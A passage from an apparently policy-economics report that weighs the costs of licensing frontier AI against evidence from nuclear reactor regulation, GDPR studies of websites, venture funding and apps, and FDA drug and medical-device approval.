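A start-up with an unusual reactor might face an extra problem, because the NRC imagined particular failures and required particular defences against them. Nearly all reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, so a company with a different coolant would probably have to work out with the regulator which defences still made sense. Suppliers also face a barrier. IFP reports that nuclear-grade components can cost up to 50 times as much as ordinary industrial ones, largely because of testing and paperwork, and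 that many manufacturers don't bother to make them.

But we can't tell how many designers the licence kept out, because American utilities bought hardly any reactors for about thirty years. A newcomer would have struggled to find a customer even if approval had been free. Several companies now have advanced designs and are looking for someone to build the first one. The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300 are meant to speed up their reviews, but that helps only if there is a buyer.

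### Which of these costs an AI licence would share

The nuclear records support only a rough ranking of what raised costs, not precise shares. American regulators probably added the most cost by changing the rules during construction. The new requirements seem to have been far cheaper to meet for a plant not yet started than for one half built, and France did well by refusing to change a design during construction.

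Applications, hearings and waiting probably cost less than changing rules did. Construction-permit reviews became much longer, but they took place before utilities had spent most of their money. The 25% increase after Calvert Cliffs is a rough upper bound on the cost of the added procedure, since the AEC also tightened its technical standards in those years. Still, changing rules weren't entirely separate from licensing, because utilities under the old system could start building before they had finished the design, and regulators then judged the plant by newer rules.

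Some of the extra cost would have come with any serious safety regime. Nobody had considered earthquakes in reactor design until a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. A regime based on liability or insurance would probably have required plants to be strengthened against earthquakes eventually. No study has separated such improvements from requirements that achieved little.

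A frontier AI licence could easily repeat the old two-step structure. Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would settle the requirements for release during training, when the developer has already committed much of its money, as the utilities had. An extra test of the finished model might be fairly cheap, but a late rule about training data could force the developer to retrain it, which would cost $1 billion in the earlier example.

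Training a frontier model takes months instead of the decade it takes to build a reactor, so fewer rules would change during a project. If a regulator makes a major change every two years on average, a ten-year construction project will face about five changes, while only about a quarter of six-month training runs will face any. An AI regulator would probably change its rules more often than that, because AI develops faster than nuclear technology.

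Most of the nuclear figures don't apply to AI. A training run doesn't have thousands of workers waiting for tools, or concrete to break up when the design changes, so we can't use the 72% or the 2.8 to estimate how much an AI licence would cost.

The NRC stopped licensing for about 11 months after Three Mile Island. A similar pause after an AI accident could hurt developers more than that one hurt utilities, because a frontier model released a year late may already be obsolete, while a reactor that opens a year late can still run for sixty years.

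One remedy is to freeze the rules when a project starts. Pielke proposes that the NRC should have to find a substantial hazard before it requires design changes during construction. This would suit AI less well, because developers and regulators often learn what a model can do only during or after training. A guarantee against new rules could help developers plan with more confidence, but the regulator might have to approve a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for when training began.

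## Before-and-after comparisons: the EU data protection law, market concentration and start-up investment

American regulators tightened the nuclear rules over more than a decade, which makes it hard to tell how much each change cost. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect for almost everyone on one day, May 25, 2018. Many researchers have therefore compared websites, apps and investment shortly before and after that date.

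The GDPR covers personal data, including the identifiers that websites use to recognise a visitor's browser. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to process personal data, and it must not collect more than it needs. People can ask a company to show them their data, correct it or delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

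Studies of the GDPR are evidence about the effects of compliance costs and legal uncertainty, but not about the effects of waiting for approval or being refused, because the GDPR, like Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does not require firms to get a licence. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they serve people inside it, so researchers have trouble finding firms that the law did not affect.

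### Websites cut their suppliers, and the small ones lost most

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or play videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to record the vendors on about 27,000 popular websites. They visited the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, connecting through France so that the sites would treat them as European visitors.

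A week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, so they relied on timing to link the fall to the GDPR. The timing is convincing because three-quarters of the fall happened within days of the start date.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of all vendors' percentage market shares. Two vendors with 50% each give an index of 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Across all vendors, the index rose from 146 to 171, or 17%.

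| Change since the week before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | −15% | 0% |
| Advertising vendors per site | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

An index of 171 is still very low, since American merger guidelines at the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. But it is low partly because the index counts each of Google's products as a separate vendor and puts all vendors in one market, even though a company that hosts videos doesn't compete with one that sells advertising. Among vendors that measure a site's audience, where Google Analytics dominates, the index rose by 5.8%, from 4,116 to 4,355. That is an increase of 239 points, and American regulators pay close attention to mergers that add 100.

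Google and Facebook lost customers too. The share of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. But smaller vendors lost proportionally more, so Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and allowed for existing trends. They found that concentration rose by 1.7%, about a tenth of the rise that Johnson and colleagues found, and that Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Their data came from computers in California, so they mostly saw what websites showed to Americans. Johnson and colleagues' estimate also covers only the week when vendor use was lowest.

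As a check, Peukert and colleagues looked at piracy websites, which probably ignore data protection law, and found no significant change in their use of vendors. A general change in web technology would probably have affected those sites too, so the finding strengthens the case that the GDPR was the cause.

### Why sites kept Google

Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, and a visitor can sue the website over a vendor's violation. The website's owner can't easily check how vendors handle data, so Peukert and colleagues argue that the best way to reduce the risk is to use fewer of them. A large company with a big legal department may look like the safest one to keep. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one dropped only one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

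The sites may have chosen large suppliers because they trusted them more, or Google's platform may have earned the sites more money. Johnson and colleagues couldn't observe prices or quality, and they consider both explanations possible. They found that concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors likely to use personal data and by only 5.6% among the others, which suggests that legal risk played a part.

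Another explanation is that large firms can get people's consent more easily, as the economists Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker had argued before the GDPR. Someone who uses a social network every day may agree to its terms without much thought, but refuse a request from an advertising company they have never heard of.

Users asked for consent may plausibly favour companies they know, but this had little effect in 2018. The concentration index rose by 25 points both among sites that used standard privacy software, such as consent pop-ups, and among sites that didn't. Few sites listed their vendors when they asked for consent, and many contacted the vendors before the visitor had answered, so users had little chance to favour a company they knew.

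Businesses that build products on other companies' AI models could behave like these websites. If the law made them partly responsible for a model's faults, they might switch to the best-known developer even if a smaller one was just as safe. A licence could reduce this effect by giving them a reason to trust a lesser-known developer, but only if that developer got one.

### Did the concentration last?

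By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their pre-GDPR levels, though advertising remained more concentrated. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to add vendors again. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, and growth at that rate would explain roughly a fifth of the recovery.

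Sites restored only a third of the links to vendors that they had cut, and most of the recovery came from sites adding vendors they had not been using before the GDPR. Still, few vendors left Europe. The largest one to disappear from sites with mostly European visitors had been on only 101 such sites.

Johnson and colleagues also studied two later events that probably made websites expect stricter enforcement. The advertising industry revised its consent standard in autumn 2020, and the French regulator set a compliance deadline for spring 2021. Vendor use fell and concentration rose both times. If weak enforcement is why the earlier increase in concentration faded, a similar effect under AI licensing could last longer, because a developer can't ignore a licence as easily as websites ignored the consent rules.

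### Fewer venture deals in Europe

In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) estimate how the GDPR affected funding for technology start-ups. They use difference-in-differences to compare the EU with the United States before and after May 2018. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and a comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

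The published study used data from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), deals fell by 30.3% for start-ups up to three years old and by about 31% for those that depended most on data. We would expect both patterns if the GDPR caused the decline. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

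The 26.1% fall is relative to American deals, so the number of European deals need not have fallen by that much. The result would be the same if European deals had stayed level while American deals grew by 35%.

Other publications have reported figures from the study that are easy to confuse. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* gives a 17.6% fall in deals, which comes from an earlier draft, while IAPP's *Academic report* gives a 36% fall in investment. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) applies what appears to be the 26.1% figure to the amount invested, but that figure is for the number of deals, which counts a $1 million deal the same as a $100 million one.

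Many of the American start-ups in the comparison group had European users and had to comply with the GDPR. The law may therefore have reduced investment in them too, which would make the estimate too low. But any deals that moved from Europe to America would be counted twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America, which would make the estimate too high. Nobody has measured which error is larger, and both could also affect the comparison with the rest of the world.

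The studies of websites suggest that the law strongly affected foreign companies. Peukert and colleagues found that even sites outside the EU with no European audience cut vendors, at least temporarily, although the GDPR didn't apply to them. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. They suspect the fines are the reason. Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, a site with few European visitors risked a large fine for very little European income.

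### Did the investment move or vanish?

There is no sign that European investors made up for the fall in American investment in EU start-ups. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, using data from 2014 to 2019. Relative to deals in American start-ups, EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

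However, some American investors stayed in Europe by joining deals that Europeans led. This was the main reason the probability of a joint deal between European and American investors rose by about 37%. A local investor may find it easier to judge whether a start-up complies with European law.

In a revised version of the same paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also measured how the gap between industries more and less exposed to data rules changed in Europe, then subtracted the change in the same gap in the United States. This "triple difference" removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. In the more exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%.

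This is better evidence that the GDPR changed what American investors did than that start-ups raised less money, because a round leaves this category as soon as a European investor joins it, even if the start-up raises the same amount.

None of these studies traced what happened to the money that American investors withheld. A fund that turned down a company in Berlin may have backed one in Boston or waited for a better offer. Some investment also went to other kinds of European companies. IAPP reports that investment in European start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50% after the GDPR.

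### Did a third of apps disappear because of the law?

The largest estimates concern mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's Play Store at some point between July 2016 and October 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%. They had no comparison group of unaffected apps, since the law covers any app that processes Europeans' data.

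Two researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it had begun using better software to detect copies and other poor-quality apps. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. It had fallen by another half a million by the end of April.

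Apple's app store is a useful comparison because the GDPR applied equally to its apps and Apple had always removed outdated ones. The store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, roughly continuing an existing decline. The estimate that the law eliminated a third of apps therefore looks much too high.

The law clearly led some developers to withdraw apps, though. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures exclude developers who had stopped making apps altogether.

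The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This makes the fall harder to attribute to Google's clean-up, because blocking only copies and junk should not have greatly reduced the number of successful apps. But Google also changed how its store recommended apps in 2018, which may have made it harder for some new apps to find users, so the evidence doesn't settle what caused the fall.

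The loss of new apps probably matters more than the withdrawals. Developers know how popular their existing apps are and will withdraw the least-used ones first. They can't predict which new apps will succeed, so a fall in launches removes some that would have become popular. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. If the GDPR caused only half of that fall, the loss due to the GDPR would be much smaller than 32%.

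### What the law cost ordinary firms

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) has a cleaner comparison group than the other studies. Using a sample of about 37,000 firms from a large cloud provider's records, it compares firms that used only European data centres with firms in the same industries that used only American ones. This leaves out most American companies with European customers.

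Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing power than they would have if they had followed the American trend. To turn these changes into a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily firms can replace data with computing. They found that this is hard, because the two are mostly useful together. The fall in storage was what the researchers would expect if data had become 22% more expensive.

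But most firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and much more on staff and equipment than on either. The 22% increase therefore raised software firms' production costs by only 0.6%, and manufacturers' by about 0.1%. Across the EU industries in the study, the added cost comes to €18.1 billion a year. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which fits the general pattern that regulation burdens small firms more.

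The estimated cost increase of less than 1% leaves out fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, which fall hardest on start-ups. It also covers only firms that were already using the cloud well before the GDPR, so it excludes companies that never started. These omissions may explain why the increase seems too small to have caused a 26% drop in venture deals.

Uncertainty could explain more of the difference. In 2018 nobody knew how regulators would interpret the law, and an investor may avoid a start-up that one ruling could ruin, even if its expected compliance costs are low. The larger fall in deals during the first six months fits this explanation. The venture estimate could also be too high. If uncertainty was the main cause, vague licensing criteria could cost AI start-ups more in lost investment than they spend on tests and paperwork.

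### The benefits these figures leave out

Several of these "costs" are partly what the law was meant to achieve. When a website drops an advertising vendor, the vendor loses a customer, but one fewer company tracks the visitor. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in third-party cookies, the small files that vendors often use to follow people between websites. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

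Nobody has a reliable estimate of what this extra privacy is worth. Reviewing the evidence in *Unlocking Growth*, Decarolis and Firullo conclude that the new rights have only partly made people better off. One reason is "consent fatigue", in which people who see pop-ups on every site stop reading them. They also blame differences between national regulators for some of the uncertainty companies face.

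A measured loss may not even be real. Goldberg points out in *Balancing Act* that a website that records fewer visits after the GDPR may have lost visitors, which is an economic loss, or may have as many as before but record fewer of them, which is a gain in privacy. A count of the AI models that developers abandoned after licensing began would be similarly ambiguous, because some would be the dangerous models that the licence was supposed to stop.

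## Approval records: delay and firm size in drug and device regulation

Drug approval, unlike the GDPR, can show us the harm caused by waiting for permission. Nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas a company can begin collecting Europeans' data before any official has looked at its methods.

After laboratory and animal tests, an American drug company needs the FDA's permission to try a drug on people, and it needs permission again to sell it. The company usually tests the drug on a small group to check safety, then on a few hundred patients to find a dose, and finally on a larger group randomly assigned to the drug, a placebo or an existing treatment. It then submits its results, and the FDA decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. Medical devices have a separate system, with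 lighter requirements for most products.

### Harmful approvals and withheld cures

The FDA can err by approving a useless or harmful product (a Type I error) or by withholding a helpful one (a Type II error). The victims of a bad approval are easy to identify, and newspapers write about them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece critical of the FDA, places the victims of a wrongly withheld drug in an "invisible graveyard". They die of their disease, as patients did before the drug existed, and their families have no reason to blame the agency.

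Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore lean towards caution, as in Carpenter's 2004 model. The standard isn't necessarily too strict, though, because drug companies know what each month of delay costs them and patients' groups also campaign for faster approval. Judging whether it is too strict requires counting both the people harmed by unsafe drugs and those harmed by waiting for good ones.

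### Peltzman and the drugs that stopped coming

Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Under the old law, a company had to show that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA didn't object within a set time. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug also worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

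In a 1973 study, Peltzman counted drugs based on a single new chemical. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 and 16 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he used the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the drug market, which predicted roughly as many as before. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and caused a net loss of $300–400 million a year through sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

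The first of three main objections is that the decline had already begun. Companies were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year at the end of the 1950s but averaged 44 a year in 1959–62, so the number must have dropped before the law could have had much effect.

New drugs also became rarer abroad. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to roughly a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to roughly a third in Britain, where the rules had tightened less. If American companies would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law halved their output per dollar, and something else caused much of the decline. Halving is still a large effect, and it agrees with Peltzman's estimate that the law doubled the cost of a drug.

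The last objection is that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Peltzman found no fall in the proportion of ineffective drugs after 1962, but he had to judge this largely by whether buyers lost interest in a drug as they gained experience with it. This test is weak because many patients would recover without treatment, and their doctors may credit the drug. When the FDA later reviewed more than 3,000 products approved before the amendments, it judged nearly a third of them ineffective. Even if this proportion applied to new chemicals, removing a third of 42 new drugs would leave 28, which wouldn't explain a fall to 16.

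Policymakers gave attempts to weigh the two errors an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to an essay on these debates from the libertarian Cato Institute. Critics of the FDA had more success with a simpler comparison. In the 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States. Drugs that reached both countries usually reached Britain first, and many more drugs were available only in Britain than only in America. The difference became known as the "drug lag". By 1976 the time needed to develop a drug had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade, according to a history of drug approval, also from the Cato Institute.

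The lag is better evidence of delay than Peltzman's count, because it comes from comparing the same drugs in two countries. But it measures only the error of delaying useful drugs, not the error of approving harmful ones. British patients had been able to buy thalidomide, for example, while the FDA had kept it off the American market.

Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, US doctors may prescribe it for others without further approval. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites this "off-label" market as evidence that medicine can manage with much less regulation. However, drugs prescribed off-label have already passed the FDA's safety review, so this evidence is mainly relevant to the requirement to prove that each use works. It can't show what would happen if companies could sell drugs that nobody had reviewed.

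### Did faster reviews save more lives than they cost?

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, in return for a promise to decide faster. The agency hired more reviewers with the money and aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

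Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs brought patients and companies a total benefit of $14–31 billion, of which companies received $7–11 billion. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the total equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. They calculated that these drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, even if the law was to blame for all of it.

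The result seems to clearly favour speed, but it is sensitive to the value assigned to a life-year. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the maximum safety cost at $5.6–16.6 billion, and the upper figure is close to the lowest estimate of the benefit.

The way Philipson and colleagues counted deaths is a more serious problem. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. Most people never report a side effect, and a heart attack in an elderly patient rarely looks like a side effect. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared patients' medical records instead. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44%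 of them fatal.

That would be about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. If each victim lost 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 630,000 to 1,000,000 life-years, at least twice the largest estimate of the life-years gained from the law.

We can't blame the user-fee law for all these deaths, though, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx later under the old system. If the law brought approval forward by one year, and that year accounted for a fifth of the drug's total harm, the law would be responsible for 125,000 to 200,000 lost life-years, which overlaps with the range of its estimated benefits. An FDA official also dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a mathematical model with too many assumptions. So we don't know whether the law saved lives on balance. But the episode shows that one rare mistake can cancel the benefit of many good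 decisions, and a study covering a few years without such a mistake would miss this.

### What deadlines do to decisions

The user-fee law also let researchers study rushed decisions. Carpenter compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the FDA found errors in his data, he published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reports in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

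These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few more corrections could change the result noticeably. Drugs approved near the deadline may also have been harder to judge, since officials can approve an easy case early.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and again linked those approvals to more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli had answered Carpenter's first study on behalf of the FDA, so he had a stake in defending the agency's record, but he also knew its files well.

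Approvals also cluster when no formal deadline applies. A Cato Institute research brief (2021) describes surges at the ends of months and years, with an implied loss of roughly $1.2–8 billion a year. It suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or re-reviewing some drugs approved during a surge before they go on sale.

If Carpenter is right, the deadline is more of a problem than the speed of review, because a drug approved a week before the deadline has had almost as much review as one approved a week after it. Hiring more reviewers could therefore shorten the wait without the same risk, but ordering the same staff to finish sooner probably couldn't.

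### A different standard for each disease

Peltzman and Philipson asked whether a change in the rules did more good than harm, while Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strict the rules should be.

A useless drug can look effective in a trial by luck. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance of this. A stricter standard would let through fewer useless drugs but reject more good ones, unless the company ran a larger trial. In simplified form, the best standard is the one that minimises

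expected harm = u × a × H₁ + (1 − u) × b × H₂

where u is the proportion of tested drugs that don't work, a is the chance of approving one of these, and b is the chance of rejecting a drug that does work. H₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug, mainly its side effects, and H₂ is the harm from withholding a good one. Isakov and her colleagues used data on the burden of each disease to compare the two harms.

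Suppose half the tested drugs work, and a trial is large enough to detect 80% of those that do while giving a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. That 2.5% standard is best if approving a useless drug does about five times as much harm as withholding a good one. If withholding a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, the FDA should accept about a 28% chance that a useless drug passes.

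Most pancreatic cancer patients die soon and have little to lose from a drug that fails, so the 2015 draft of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* put the best significance threshold for trials of pancreatic cancer drugs at 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was below the usual 2.5%, so the usual standard is too lenient. For a hypothetical heart-failure device, the same approach gave 3.2%, close to what regulators already use.

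These results suggest that a single standard for every disease is a mistake, which is different from saying that the FDA is too strict. The exact thresholds depend on disputed values, such as how to weigh a side effect against a month of life. The calculation also takes the supply of drugs as given, but a more lenient standard might encourage companies to develop more treatments for pancreatic cancer, or to submit more useless ones.

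### The first applicant teaches the regulator

In Carpenter's model, the first drug for a disease gets approved faster than its followers. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found the opposite for high-risk medical devices. The first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than later ones, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Her data covered 847 approvals in 249 categories between 1977 and 2007, according to MDDI's *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

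The delay seemed to depend on whether anyone knew which tests the FDA would want and how it would judge them. Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with it. In a 2014 summary of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern reports that later applicants' approval times fell by about 40% when the FDA published formal guidance on a type of device.

The maker of the first device of its kind has to work out a suitable test with the regulator. Its competitors can then use the same test, so each company has a reason to let another go first. Going first is much less of a disadvantage for drug companies, because nearly all of them run the same sequence of trials.

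The 40% figure may overstate the effect of guidance. The FDA can write guidance only after it has learnt something about a device, and that knowledge would probably speed up later reviews even if the agency published nothing.

Stern estimated that a delay of 7.2 months costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. A summary of her work, the Smith School of Business's *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, finds that the delay uses up 16–21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

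Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. The proportion of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among the first followers. If such firms made up 40% of followers, they would make up 19–30% of pioneers. This fits the idea that small firms can't afford the longer wait for approval, but pioneers also need more money for engineering and for persuading doctors to try something new, so approval may be only part of the reason.

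Delay can also shorten the time a product is sold under patent, because a patent normally runs from the application date rather than the first sale. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model of this effect in the European Union. In the model, giving makers of the riskiest devices three more years of protection would raise their development effort by about 13%. Nobody has yet observed such an increase.

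### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical devices that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class, whereas most studies of regulation examine rules that became stricter.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need clinical evidence, and companies in one survey spent an average of $75 million on the process. A Class II device usually only has to be shown to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which cost companies an average of $24 million and delayed the product by ten months. For most Class I devices, the company just registers with the FDA. Class III devices therefore need a strict licence, Class II devices need a less strict one, and most Class I devices don't need one.

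Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare devices that changed class with similar ones that did not. He tried three comparison groups, including devices that the FDA reclassified only later, and found no sign that trends had differed between the groups before reclassification.

| Outcome | Strict licence to lighter licence (Class III to II) | Lighter licence to registration (Class II to I) |
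|---|---|---|
| Device types in the main analysis | 12 | 56 |
| Innovation | Patents and device applications up 140–337% | Patents up 62%, but not significantly in the preferred comparison |
| New firms in patent records | Up 164–284% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

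In FDA records, the number of new firms entering a device type each year rose by 600% after a move from Class III to Class II. The starting rate was 0.1 a year, so this was an increase from one new firm every ten years to about seven. That is still few entrants in any single market, though the increase could matter a great deal across a whole industry.

The firms with the least experience of FDA approval increased their device applications by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. The inexperienced firms started from a lower base, which inflates their percentage. Still, Rogers found that firm size and FDA experience were unrelated in his data, so the difference looks like evidence that experience is an advantage apart from money. He infers that knowledge of how to get a device approved tends to stay inside the firms that have it.

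Established firms also benefited, with about five times as many entering the newly relaxed categories as before. This suggests that strict approval had protected the firms already in each category from other experienced companies as well as from start-ups.

The price result is less certain than it looks. Rogers could link only 15 of the 56 device types to the price of a medical procedure, and he used an AI model to make the links. When he used links made by human experts instead, the estimated fall in price was less than half as large, though still statistically significant.

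The most surprising result is that serious injuries fell when the FDA stopped checking a device. Rogers attributes this to liability. Courts had often protected manufacturers from lawsuits if the FDA had cleared their device, and a move to Class I removed that defence. Safety improved more among big firms, which have more to lose in court, than among small firms, which can escape large damages by going bankrupt. Rogers also examined devices that the FDA deregulated in 2015, after they had lost this legal protection, and found no improvement in their safety. This supports his explanation and means that dropping the approval requirement did not make devices safer by itself.

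When the FDA moved a type of device to a less strictly regulated class, the share of serious events among reported problems tended to rise for newer types and fall for older ones. The dividing line was about 30 years on the market for a move from Class III to Class II, and 63 years for a move from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough, especially the second, because the relationship with age was weak in one of the study's checks. The FDA had also chosen devices that it already considered relatively safe, so we can't infer from these results what would happen if it relaxed the rules for an average Class III device.

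### From drugs that last decades to models that last months

A successful drug can remain useful for decades, while a frontier AI model may face a better competitor within months. If a model sells well for a year before something better replaces it, the extra 7.2 months that Stern measured would take up 60% of that year, compared with 16–21% of a device pioneer's time alone in the market.

This calculation applies only if competitors don't have to wait as long. If every developer waits 7.2 months, the model's replacement arrives 7.2 months late too, so the model still gets its full year of sales. Unequal delays therefore damage competition. When delays are equal, the harm falls mainly on users, who always have older models than they otherwise would. How much users lose depends on how fast models improve. If the yearly benefit from AI grows by 50% a year, a permanent six-month delay removes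 about 18% of the benefit available at any time. The same delay removes only about 1.5% of the benefit from medicines if that benefit grows by 3% a year.

So the drug studies probably understate what a month of delay would cost in AI, even though an AI review should take fewer months.

The argument for leniency towards deadly diseases doesn't transfer easily to AI either. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug bears the risk and receives any benefit. With a dangerous AI model, the people who benefit from early release may not be the people it harms. The formula from Isakov and her colleagues still applies, but H₁ would have to include harm to everyone else. If that harm could be catastrophic, the best standard could be very strict, even for a model that would help millions of people.

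Rogers's results offer limited support for replacing an AI licence with liability. They suggest that lawsuits can partly replace a regulator when the product is old, its faults are well known and the maker can pay for the damage. A new frontier model meets neither of the first two conditions, and even the largest developer, like the small device firms that went bankrupt, would be unable to pay for a catastrophe. The results are more useful for deciding how to regulate older models. A regulator could move models to a more lightly regulated class once similar ones had been in wide use for some time without serious harm. Three decades would be far too long to wait in AI, but nobody knows the right period.

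Stern's finding about pioneers probably applies best to AI, since developers and regulators would also have to work out together how to test something new. The first applicants for an AI licence would almost certainly be the largest developers, which can afford to teach the regulator. Smaller firms could follow at lower cost if the regulator publishes what it learns, but incumbents would gain an advantage if it shares that knowledge only in private correspondence with the first applicants. Guidance would also need frequent revision, because tests written for one generation of models may not suit the next, and a start-up with an unusual design could have to pay to teach the regulator how to test it.

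## Estimating the value of innovation that never happened

Stern could measure delays to new medical devices because the devices eventually went on sale. A product that nobody made has no price, sales or patents. Economists can estimate its value only by using a model or by finding a place or industry where similar products did appear. Each of the four methods below depends on an assumption that can't be fully checked against data, and dropping that assumption can change the estimate severalfold.

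### Demand curves and the late arrival of the mobile phone

A demand curve shows how many people would buy a product at each price. Suppose 10 million people subscribe to a service that sells at cost for $10 a month, and a million of them would cancel for every extra dollar, so nobody would pay $20. Subscribers who would have paid more than $10 gain the difference. The total gain, called consumer surplus, is the area of the triangle between the curve and the price, which is ½ × 10 million × $10, or $50 million a month.

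Suppose the government adds a $1 tax to the service's $10 price. A million people cancel, and the other nine million pay $9 million in tax, which the government can spend on something useful. The net loss is only the surplus of the people who cancelled, ½ × 1 million × $1, or $0.5 million. If a regulator keeps the service off the market instead, society loses the whole $50 million surplus, 100 times the loss from the tax.

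*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) uses this reasoning to estimate what Americans lost in the years they went without voicemail and mobile phones. It treats a missing product as one priced so high that nobody would buy it, which economists call its virtual price.

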